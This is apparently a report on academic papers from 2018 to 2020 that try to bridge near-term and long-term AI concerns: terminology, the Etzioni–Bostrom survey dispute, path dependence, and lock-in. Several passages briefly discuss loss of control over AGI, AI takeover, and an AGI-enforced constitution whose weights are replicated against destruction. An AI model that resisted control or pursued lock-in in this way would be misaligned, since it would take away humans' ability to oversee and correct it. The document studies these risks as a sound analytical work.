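# The case for common ground between near-term and long-term AI concerns: the academic papers of 2018 to 2020

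## The dispute the papers addressed, and the papers themselves

Near-term concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) are worries about harm from systems that people use now or will use soon. For example, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending may wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones, or a self-driving car may injure a pedestrian. Long-term concerns are worries about much more capable future AI, or about effects of AI that last for generations. One is that people will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Philosophers class that danger as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Another is that states will race to build advanced AI, damaging international security and permanently changing who holds power.

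People concerned about near-term AI and people concerned about long-term AI have often argued in public about which concerns deserve attention. Between 2018 and 2020 a small group of researchers, several of them at Cambridge and Oxford, replied that the two sides share problems, methods and policy interests. This report calls their works "the bridging papers", after *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019). *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* by Baum (2018) named the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists want it to go to radically transformative AI that may come later. Baum admitted that this was a generalization, since some experts support both claims.

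### The dispute by 2016

The futurist position is nearly as old as the field. As Baum recounts, I. J. Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they left human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and some avoided the subject of human-level AI for fear of losing respectability. Two developments then revived the argument. Deep learning, a method of training many-layered networks on data, began to yield useful products, which raised interest in near-term AI and made dramatic long-term projections look more plausible. And in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

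Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that such a system could do enormous harm, and that people should start work on the problem well in advance. Two writers who shared this worry explained in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) that the case did not depend on malice or a sudden breakthrough. They feared that a capable system would wipe out humanity as a side effect, and they thought human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. They wanted to act early because the research and coordination needed to make such systems safe would probably take several decades.

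Many AI researchers were not persuaded by Bostrom. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that prominent figures in the field considered his basic views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the comparison that people remembered. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He granted that Mars might one day have too many people and that this would then be a pressing problem, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now." His argument was about tractability, or whether anyone can do useful work on a problem today, and it left open how bad the problem would be.

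Ng did worry about AI's effects on society, and jobs were his main example. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that when Ng repeated the Mars line at a conference in March 2016, he added that he had no objection to other people forming committees on killer robots, as long as he did not have to sit on one. A year later he took a harder tone, telling an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI was serving to whitewash the more serious issue of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). This was a different complaint from the one about Mars, because work on a remote problem might be useless but harmless, whereas Ng was now describing talk that hid a real problem.

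Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, had made the same kind of charge in the New York Times, in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). She wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today." She meant the sexism and racism that developers were building into algorithms that categorize people and choose which advertisements they see. She added that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, while for people already facing marginalization "the threats are here" (quoted in Boing Boing).

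In October 2016 Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo set out the presentist case at more length in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, drawing on four White House workshops they had helped to organize that summer. They argued that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, yet there was no agreed method for assessing the sustained effects on the people concerned. One of their cases was an investigation by the news organization ProPublica of the reoffending scores that many judges used, which found that the algorithms were almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Another was a machine-learning technique for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients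 straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, which the developers had used for training.

These cases are good evidence that flawed systems were in use, or close to it, in places where errors hurt people, but they don't support the charge of distraction. For that, Crawford and Calo would have needed to show that money or attention had moved from courts and hospitals to superintelligence, which their article did not measure.

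The most detailed exchange of the period concerned a survey. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016 under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, had sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf that March, asking when they thought we would achieve superintelligence in Bostrom's sense of the word. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

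The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Bostrom had expressly declined to claim that humanity was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". They also objected that Etzioni had asked about dates but drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, yet he was worried. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

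Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument about the survey. Three quarters of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence eventually, which fits Bostrom's position at least as well as Etzioni's. Both surveys measured only what researchers thought of the risk. Etzioni's response, which the magazine printed below theirs, was conciliatory. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he maintained that they still differed on many details.

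Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, later used this exchange as an example of two camps talking past each other. They thought Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about when superintelligence would arrive than about the importance and tractability of working on its risks now. That seems right, and it makes Ng's objection the harder one for futurists to answer. A danger decades away is worth attention today if preparation takes decades and can usefully begin now. The writers of 2014 said this was so, Ng denied it, and a survey about arrival dates could not settle their disagreement.

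### The papers

Baum (2016) first proposed a way out before the exchange had finished, in a column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 6 October 2016. He wrote that nobody had to choose between the two sets of threats, because some actions would reduce both. His 2018 paper developed that idea into a full argument. Viktoriya Krakovna then addressed the complaint about distraction in a blog post, *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018), where she went through the resources over which the two kinds of work might compete. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite her post alongside the academic work.

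Other papers approached the subject less directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) and *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) examined the neglected period between immediate and far-future impacts. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) is the least closely related. It concerns value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with appropriate human values, and brings together moral philosophers and engineers. A year later, Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi made the link to the wider dispute more explicit in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), subtitled "from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety". *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) asked how the two communities might cooperate on policy.

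| Authors | Institution | Venue | Date | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | *AI & Society* | Online June 2017; issue of 2018 | Presentists and futurists should regroup around AI's effects on society. |
| Krakovna | Future of Life Institute (publisher) | Institute website, after her own blog | 29 January 2018 | Immediate and longer-term safety work hardly compete, and some problems matter to both. |
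| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | *Nature Machine Intelligence* | January 2019 | The two sets of issues are connected, so each camp has reason to heed the other's work. |
| Parson and colleagues | University of California, Los Angeles | AI PULSE Papers | 8 February 2019 | Mid-term impacts need study, starting with the actors whose decisions shape AI. |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Universities of Oxford and Cambridge | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | February 2020 | "Near-term" and "long-term" blur four separate differences in priorities. |
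| Gabriel | DeepMind | *Minds and Machines* | Preprint January 2020; issue of 2020 | Alignment is a moral question and a technical one, and the two depend on each other. |
| Baum | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | *Information* | 2020 | AI of an intermediate period may matter to presentists and futurists alike. |
| Stix and Maas | Eindhoven University of Technology; University of Cambridge | *AI and Ethics* | January 2021 | The two groups can support the same policies for different reasons. |

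Two of the papers do not fit neatly within 2018 to 2020. Baum's first paper went online in June 2017 and appeared in print in 2018, which is why Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh cite it as a work of 2017. Stix and Maas published their article in January 2021, but it belongs with the others because they take up the proposal to bridge the two communities and try to turn it into policy.

The works also did not come mainly from Cambridge and Oxford. Only two of the eight come entirely from those universities: the two-page comment by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and the conference paper by Prunkl and Whittlestone. Maas was at Cambridge, but Stix was at Eindhoven. Baum, Krakovna, Gabriel and the four authors at Los Angeles all worked elsewhere, and Baum was the first to publish the argument.

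All eight works came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at a time when advanced AI was a more remote subject for most readers. They did not end the dispute. Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on AI safety, said that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Häggström thought Aaronson had put it too sharply, but that the remark was still truer than one might wish.

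### Three kinds of claim

"Common ground" can mean several things, and the authors do not always keep them apart.

One claim is that the issues are connected because what people do about AI now changes what happens with AI later. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh make this claim when they tell those with long-term concerns to look at the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Testing this causal claim requires evidence about whether early choices about a technology persist in the respects that matter for much more capable systems.

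A stronger claim is that the research problems are the same. Krakovna gives two examples of problems she considers highly relevant in both the immediate and the longer term. They are interpretability, the study of how a system arrives at its outputs, and adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so that a system gets them wrong. For the claim to hold, a method that works on a present system has to keep working, or at least teach researchers something useful, when systems are far more capable.

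The remaining claim is that the two groups can act together while disagreeing. Stix and Maas borrow the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where people agree on a concrete measure but differ over the reasons for it. The evidence for this claim has to come from politics. Someone must find measures that both groups want, and the agreement must last once those measures begin to require sacrifices.

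The pneumonia case shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose that a government made hospitals test such software on groups missing from its training records before using it. Presentists and futurists might both support the rule, the presentists to protect patients with asthma and the futurists because they want governments to get into the habit of testing AI before release. That would be joint action even if the habit never formed. If the habit did form and lasted for decades, the issues would also be connected. But it would still not follow that checking for missing patients has anything in common, as research, with checking whether a superintelligent system is safe.

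## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity

Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in their 2020 paper that people who write about AI often use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean something other than time, and that this loose usage causes confusion and adds to the conflict between the two sides.

They accepted dividing up the field, but thought the terms "near-term" and "long-term" divided it badly and had become too prominent. Research on AI, ethics and society involves philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers, economists and others, who need some way to describe their agendas, find collaborators and spot gaps. Researchers could sort the work by sector, such as medicine or the military, or by discipline. But AI's effects cut across both, so it may also help to sort the work by what researchers care about and assume.

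### What the labels mix together

The usual examples of near-term issues are data privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. Prunkl and Whittlestone noticed that, besides being close in time, these issues are concrete, already fairly well understood by researchers, and the result of recent progress in narrow machine-learning systems. The long-term category may have begun with superintelligence, but it has widened to include other developments with lasting consequences. A 2016 White House report referred to "long-term concerns of AGI", which implied that all long-term concerns were about AGI.

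Each label therefore names a cluster of features that often occur together. Near-term issues tend to arise now or soon, from current or foreseeable systems, and mostly have immediate consequences. Long-term issues tend to arise far in the future, from large advances in capability, and could have severe and very long-lasting consequences. An issue can have some of the features in a cluster and lack the rest, so the labels are not points on a scale. For example, software already on sale might cause a harm that lasts for a century.

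Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions on which research priorities differ:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study AI's immediate effects on society or its possible effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to work on issues that researchers understand fairly well or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider impacts of every size or to give priority to those that may be very large.

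All four are matters of degree, and they are partly linked. Anyone looking for the largest possible impacts may have to accept more speculation. Capabilities and impacts both relate to time, so the paper treats them as two rival meanings of "near-term" and "long-term". It suggests that certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing one kind of work over another.

To show this mixing, they collected phrases from five earlier works and sorted them by dimension. Four are by Baum, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, by Parson and colleagues, and by Krakovna. The fifth is a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy by the researcher Miles Brundage.

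| Source | What makes an issue near-term | What makes an issue long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Baum | Capabilities: the AI exists or soon will | Capabilities: the AI is radically transformative |
| Brundage | Impacts: society is grappling with the issue today | Capabilities: the issue arises only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Certainty: the players and parameters are fairly clear | Impacts and certainty: the concern is further off and less certain |
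| Parson and colleagues | Impacts: an existing or imminent application touches existing legal, political or social concerns | Extremity: the risk is existential |
| Krakovna | Impacts: people face the problem today | No phrase listed |

One problem with Brundage's definitions is that an issue can be both near-term and long-term, or neither. If society is already struggling with online disinformation, and much more advanced AI would make it far worse, that issue is both. Damage from a system in use today that nobody will notice for fifty years would be neither, because society isn't grappling with it yet and it doesn't require more advanced AI.

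Only Baum keeps to one dimension for both labels, and even his entry doesn't fit it neatly. "Transformative" describes a technology's impact on society. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) proposed three levels of transformative AI and tied each to a different level of societal change. By that standard, Baum's phrase about futurists belongs at least partly under impacts.

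The table is good evidence that writers use the terms loosely, but weaker evidence that this does harm, because most of the phrases come from passing descriptions and readers could usually tell from context what the writer meant.

### The plot of capabilities against impacts

Prunkl and Whittlestone next drew a plot with AI capabilities on the horizontal axis, from current systems to far more advanced ones, and impacts on the vertical axis, from immediate to very long-term.

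A biased sentencing tool, such as the reoffending-score software that ProPublica investigated, goes at the bottom left because courts already have the software and defendants serve the extra time now. An accident with a self-driving car belongs nearby, perhaps a little further right, because driving in traffic takes a more capable system than scoring defendants. Loss of control over AGI goes at the top right because the AI would be far more advanced and the consequences might be permanent.

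Existing surveillance technology that changes privacy norms for generations goes at the top left. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, which copied billions of images from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, built a search engine for faces, and licensed it to more than 600 law enforcement agencies without public scrutiny. If people who grow up with such tools stop expecting to walk down a street unrecognized, and their children never expect it, present-day software will have had a very long-term effect.

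Under the old labels, surveillance counts as near-term because privacy is a standard near-term example, and the effect of surveillance on later generations is easy to miss. The authors' main practical worry was that researchers who conflate capabilities with impacts may neglect the long-term effects of current systems. They also asked whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, the sentencing tool belongs in two places on the plot. The extra months in prison stay at the bottom, but if they deprive a family of income and schooling, and the children never make up the loss, that part of the harm belongs much higher.

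Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in the upper left, as work on the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term AI, and said they had chosen it mainly because others had neglected it. They placed the AI Now Institute, a New York University group whose 2018 report Crawford co-wrote, at the bottom left. They placed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford along the top, from left to right, and showed Whittlestone's centre at Cambridge covering a wider range. They relied on their own impressions for these placements and did not count publications to show which areas were empty.

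The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a related argument for studying the space between the clusters. Work on current harms tends to react to scandals, such as the racial bias in parole ratings or the data breaches that followed DeepMind's collaboration with the Royal Free Hospital in London, while work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions today. The paper proposes studying the next 5 to 15 years, when impacts may be close enough to prepare for but not yet entrenched. Baum's 2020 paper on medium-term AI lists six ways of defining such periods, so the middle of the plot needs careful labelling too.

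The vertical axis is also ambiguous, because "impacts" covers both when an issue arises and how long its consequences last, which the paper had first listed separately. If AGI arrived in three years and people lost control of it within a week, the impact would come soon and last forever. It would go at the bottom right if height means date and at the top right if height means duration. This ambiguity hardly mattered while most people thought AGI was decades away, but it matters more if the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* is right that transformative impacts could emerge within years.

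The axis also has no defined scale, so "very long-term" could mean fifty years or the whole future of humanity. A change in privacy norms that lasts only two generations may not interest someone concerned with extinction.

### What Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about

Prunkl and Whittlestone used the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as evidence that the labels do harm. Of the four dimensions, Etzioni's survey addressed capabilities and Bostrom's argument extremity, so the two men could accept the same dates and still disagree about the danger.

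The two sides disagreed about how to interpret surveys that gave similar dates. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's results with those of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom and found them much alike.

Prunkl and Whittlestone put tractability near the heart of the disagreement, but it is not one of their four dimensions. It differs from certainty, because people can be sure of a problem and have no idea what to do about it, or can prepare usefully for something that may never happen. Ng's remark about Mars illustrates the difference. They cite it once as an example of preferring problems that are certain to speculative ones, and again as an example of doubting that anyone can work productively on advanced AI. The second reading fits his words better, and a fifth dimension for tractability would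 have covered it.

They also did not dismiss the question of dates altogether. Later in the paper they say that much of the disagreement over advanced AI seems to depend on whether large advances are possible any time soon. That fits poorly with their use of Etzioni as an example of someone who missed the point. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who thinks superintelligence is close has more reason to hurry, so Etzioni was asking about something that affects many people's priorities.

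### The beliefs behind the priorities

The authors suspected that the tension between certainty and extremity was a central cause of the division. Open Philanthropy, a funder that prioritized risks from advanced AI, said that, other things equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Dafoe's research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute focused on extreme risks. Critics such as Crawford, who complained about distraction, gave more weight to certainty.

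Other differences are moral. Some people think we owe more to people alive today than to future generations. Some think we should help the worst off first, and they are likely to work on AI and social justice regardless of their views on speculative risks.

People also have factual disagreements about how fast AI will progress, how much damage a loss of privacy would do, and how far anyone can foresee or influence the future. Someone who expects sudden progress will want to prepare for advanced AI at once, while someone who expects slow progress can deal with today's problems first.

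People within each camp differ in these beliefs, which the two labels obscure. One group may work on current AI because it wants to help people alive now, another because it thinks advanced AI is very far off, and a third because it considers today's problems as serious as any that may follow. News of rapid progress should make the group that thinks advanced AI is far off reconsider its focus. The group that prioritizes people alive now has much less reason to do so, unless the new systems threaten those people too.

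Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers say whether they mean capabilities or impacts when they write "near-term" or "long-term", and treat both as matters of degree. They also wanted researchers to state the assumptions behind their projects. As examples, they cited Dafoe, who declared in his agenda that he was focusing on extreme risks, although they thought he could have explained the choice further, and Parson and colleagues, who said they chose an intermediate period because it suited their expertise and received less attention. Their third recommendation was that researchers try to understand the motives of people with other priorities, and they suggested that conferences, workshops and journals could give researchers a place to argue about fundamentals. Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped for more collaboration, less hostility, more coherent research agendas, and the discovery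 of topics that fit neither label.

### Whether clearer words would reduce the conflict

Clearer terms can resolve a disagreement that comes from a misunderstanding. If one researcher uses "long-term" to mean "harm from AGI" and another uses it to mean "harm that lasts", they may find that they have nothing to argue about. But Prunkl and Whittlestone did not show that much of the hostility came from such misunderstandings, and their own account of certainty and extremity suggests that a good deal of it didn't. A funder that wants to prevent the largest harms and a critic who wants to stop the harms we can already see may understand each other and still disagree about how to spend the money.

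The complaint about distraction continued after the paper was published. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered a poll in which half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 percent or more. Critics objected that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. Crawford made a similar argument in 2016. The persistence of the complaint isn't a fair test of the paper's recommendations, because there is no sign that the people involved had adopted them. But the critics called the scenarios "speculative", so they were already arguing about certainty, and a better definition of "long-term" would not have answered them.

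The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* points out that some objections to studying future technology are moral rather than factual. More precise terms may help with a factual objection by making clear what someone is predicting, but they do little to address the moral objection that it is wrong to spend effort on future systems while present ones hurt people.

Advocates also choose labels for their appeal. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Long termism vs existential risk* mentions message tests in which "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". That gives an organization that wants public support a reason to keep the vaguer term.

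Even the factual disagreements may be harder to settle than Prunkl and Whittlestone implied. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined the dispute over whether AGI will transform society, leaving aside whether the change would be good or bad. They called those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and divided each camp by how much its members claim to know. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-run forecasts about technology but dispute the transformationalists' models. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can make meaningful forecasts that far ahead, or that shorter-term forecasts should come first.

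According to Fisher and Severini, anyone in this debate has to answer three questions, even if they only assume the answers. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognize it? How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology? And will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stall?

They picture innovation as a race between new ideas and bottlenecks, or obstacles to progress. If ideas grow faster than bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next one easier, leading to runaway progress. If bottlenecks grow faster, each innovation is harder than the last and progress stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, progress is steady.

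We can't tell from the history of technology which of these outcomes to expect. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but he argues that each new technology builds on earlier ones and rises more steeply, so that progress as a whole is exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that the whole process may be one large S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle. Early on, an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so both men can fit their curves to much of the same historical record. Other evidence favors the skeptics. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study of several industries which suggested that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

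Fisher and Severini were also wary of surveys, which Bostrom relied on for his dates. About 68 percent of the respondents in his survey with Müller came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and people who answer questions about AGI have probably already decided that it is worth discussing. Fisher and Severini concluded that technical expertise cannot settle the matter, and that philosophers, political theorists and others should join the debate. If they are right, researchers who follow Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to state their assumptions will find that they hold different views of history and have no experiment to decide between them.

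This seems too pessimistic about shorter forecasts, which we can check against events. Fisher and Severini themselves report that Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, whereas the American figure is now around 92 percent. They also note that the economist Daron Acemoglu, a prominent skeptic, limited his analysis of AI to the next ten years. A claim that AI will transform society within a few years falls inside that period, so both sides can check it.

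The heavy burden of proof falls mostly on those who call AGI inevitable. Someone who cares about extreme risks only needs to think that AGI is a serious possibility. This still leaves a tension between certainty and extremity, because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe has to be before it deserves attention, and no theory of technological progress can settle that disagreement.

Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped to ease that tension by finding issues with high stakes that are also grounded in current trends. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) attempted something similar by describing causal pathways from AI systems to existential risk that do not depend on hypothetical future capabilities. They concentrated on AI's effects on power and on information security. Such work avoids guessing what AGI will be like, but only the start of each pathway is well understood. For example, police forces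 use facial recognition. To connect this to a permanent loss of political freedom, a researcher has to predict that governments would use it to suppress opposition, that nobody could reverse this, and that it would last.

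## How present choices about AI could shape long-term outcomes

A police force's face-recognition system can affect people a century from now only if something about it lasts that long. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh based *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* on the claim that some things do. They wrote that technology can show strong path dependence, meaning that earlier choices narrow or steer later ones. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) used their point against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He quoted them as saying that "decisions people face in the future might be heavily constrained by decisions made now."

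### The argument in steps

The case that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh put to people with long-term concerns has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Choices that people make now about a technology can heavily constrain the choices they have later.
2. People are now choosing research directions, policies and collaborations on AI.
3. Some of these choices could significantly affect long-term outcomes, including what happens if AI gains broad superhuman abilities.
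4. People who care about those outcomes therefore have good reason to take work on present issues seriously.

The papers also made a shorter argument to people with near-term concerns. Those who worry about the long term spend much of their time forecasting and planning for contingencies, and people dealing with present harms could use the results. Suppose an official is writing rules for software that reads medical scans. If she learns from a good forecast that such software will soon choose treatments as well, she can write rules that cover both.

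Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh asked only that each side take the other's work seriously, not that anyone change jobs. Even so, the argument about path dependence needs a premise that isn't in the list, which is that someone can tell whether a present choice will do good or harm in the long term. If nobody can, a person who cares about 2100 has no reason to prefer one option to the other, even if the decision will matter enormously by then.

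### How a choice could last

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes path dependence as past decisions having an outsized influence on later ones, for example by making one option more expensive than another. Lock-in is a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice rules out the alternatives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. In such cases, technical merit often matters less than the money people have already spent and their need to match what everyone else uses. But a choice can last a long time without settling much that people care about. The gauge did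 not determine how safe trains would be or who could afford to ride them.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, used a stricter standard for long-term impact. They looked for effects on the far future, which they defined as starting perhaps 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a technology. An effect counted if it made a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely, helped lock in important features of the world for an extremely long time, or otherwise made the world persistently better or worse. They identified possible effects in science, cooperation and conflict, power, public knowledge, and the values that guide humanity, but were often unsure whether these effects would be good or bad.

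The survey is organized by the part of life that AI might change. To judge whether a present choice will still matter in a century, we also need to know what would make its effects last.

Technical standards last when many people build on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the internet, where early design decisions persisted even as risks emerged. AI developers are making similar decisions about interfaces, datasets and whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Jedlička calls the traces of such decisions "foundational imprints" and thinks developers may pass some of them from one model to the next. But a company that replaces its model every few months has far more opportunities to drop a bad feature than a railway company with thousands of miles of track. Published weights are an exception, because nobody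 can recall copies other people have downloaded.

Institutions last when they have staff, money and legal powers, and when other organizations come to depend on them. They fade when a new government cuts their budget or when the companies they oversee gain control of them. An institution built for a present problem might also help with a later one. Clarke and Whittlestone, for example, found it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, but they thought that successful control of these weapons would be a valuable rehearsal and precedent for governing advanced AI. Countries that stay out of such arrangements may find it hard to change them later. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) warns that African governments could end up under rules for advanced AI that other countries wrote without them.

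A law can outlive its authors, especially if it is hard to amend. The United States Constitution has preserved some of its authors' values, in modified form, for more than two centuries. An ordinary statute is easier to repeal, and it can lose its effect without repeal if officials stop enforcing it or new products fall outside its definitions. Clarke and Whittlestone note that companies lobby to preserve rules that benefit them, which may help keep a law in place.

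Norms, which Baum also expected to last, depend on people continuing to teach and enforce them. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes, wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology. Later their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and "social habit". Habits weaken when young people do not pick them up. People may also rebel against a technology because it feels forced on them, which psychologists call reactance.

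Concentrated power is more dangerous because its holders can use it to stay in power. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a group that uses AI surveillance and manipulation to find and suppress its opponents. But rulers have lost power through death, rebellion, foreign rivals or their own mistakes, and a small lead in AI would not protect anyone from all of these.

Damage to public knowledge can also reinforce itself. If convincing fakes teach people to distrust every source, they will also distrust sources that correct the fakes. The damage fades if people find reliable ways to check what they see, or if newspapers, universities and health agencies win back trust. But even if it fades within ten years, it might do permanent harm first. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine a pandemic worse than Covid-19 in which people die because they reject sound medical advice.

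So an effect can matter in the long run without lasting, as long as it is present when something irreversible happens.

### Whether later changes would swamp early ones

Many people doubt that anything we do now, apart from preventing extinction, will make a predictable difference in the distant future. Wars, inventions and new generations have undone most attempts to fix the shape of society, and they may undo ours too. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to answer this worry that our effects will "wash out."

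The essay sets three conditions that an effect must meet to escape the objection. It must be path-dependent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. It must last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan. And it must predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

Forethought accepts that very little in the past has met these conditions. Rulers died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and could not set up institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Unexpected inventions, disasters and rivals also upset their plans. Forethought argues that advanced AI might soon remove most of these limits. The essay compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot.

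The most detailed example is a constitution that AGI enforces. A dominant country, company or alliance would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It would then put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or build all police and military robots to obey the same constitution. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Finally, it would reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept its goal. The essay compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, on how to interpret the American constitution.

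A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. Suppose its leaders can make it very likely that they will hold power for 10 years. If they use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, they may never lose power. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone can build institutions that last forever.

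This answers the historical objection only if someone builds AGI, controls it well enough to give it a stable goal, and either dominates the world or reaches treaties that AGI can enforce, all of which are uncertain. The essay's figures are also one author's judgments. He expects events this century to reduce the uncertainty about how good the future will be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover, but he does not derive that number from a model.

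The reply does help Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in one respect, because it shortens the time a present choice has to last. A rule or alliance would only need to survive until AGI arrived, perhaps ten or twenty years, and AGI might then preserve it. Forethought speculates that the framers of the American constitution could turn out to have shaped the very long term in this way, if the United States leads in superintelligence and the institutions that follow keep liberal values.

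But the same reasoning narrows the range of present issues that matter for long-term outcomes. Who controls the leading AI companies, whether governments can inspect their work, and whether rival states trust each other could all affect what happens when AGI arrives. A rule about testing hospital software on patients with asthma may be excellent because of what it does for patients, but it is much harder to connect to the arrival of AGI.

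### The Collingridge dilemma

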